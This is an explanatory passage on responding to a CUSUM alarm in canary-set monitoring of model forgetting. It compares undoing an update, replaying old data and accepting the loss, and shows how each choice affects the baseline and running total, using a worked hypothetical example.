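A detected change is not evidence of forgetting, because the prompts are random and have no right answers, and the method is designed to react to any change, including new hardware, a different compiler or an update that improves the model. Finding out whether anything got worse still requires a canary set. The inexpensive check can show when to rerun the canary questions. If the canary score falls but the check finds no change, users should first look for a fault in their own prompt or grader.

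### How each response affects later monitoring

If the alarm came from a changed prompt or grader, developers should correct the affected scores and recalculate the running total instead of resetting it to zero. If the model has lost an ability, they can undo the update, retrain the model with old data, or accept the loss.

| Response | Baseline | Running total | Main risk for later monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
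| Undo the update | Stays the same | Returns to its value at the restored version | The restored version may already have the loss |
| Replay old data | Stays the same | Restarts at zero after a successful test on fresh questions | A partial repair leaves a smaller loss that is slow to detect |
| Accept the loss | Moves to the new level | Restarts at zero | Repeated resets allow accuracy to fall without limit |

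Undoing the update is the simplest option for monitoring, because the old baseline and reference version remain valid. But the estimated date of the loss may be wrong. In the invented run, developers would restore the version from round 4, which has about a 29% chance of already having lost the ability, so they should test it on fresh questions before relying on it. They also lose whatever the later updates taught the model, and the same training data may cause the same damage if they use it again.

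Replay keeps more of the new learning and can restore access to old knowledge. In Zheng and colleagues' experiment with invented people, mixing 20% of the old data into the new training gave 77% accuracy on the original people, compared with 11% without any old data, but this was still short of full recovery. If replay brings the running example's model back only to 88%, a CUSUM that restarts at zero will take about 16 weeks on average to raise another alarm.

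Developers can reasonably accept the loss if the old ability no longer matters much or the update brings larger gains elsewhere. The detector then needs a new baseline, or it will keep raising alarms about the same loss. *A CUSUM approach to the detection of copy-number neutral loss of heterozygosity* (2017), which searches for altered stretches of DNA, restarts its sum at the estimated change-point and treats the new level as normal. Developers can do the same with a canary monitor, but they should measure the new level in a fresh run, because the scores that raised the alarm tend to be lower than the model's true new level.

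If the baseline is reset to 85%, detecting a further fall to 80% takes about a third longer than detecting the fall from 90% to 85%, because evidence builds up more slowly. Two such resets would also allow a ten-point decline, so developers still need a minimum score that no reset can lower.
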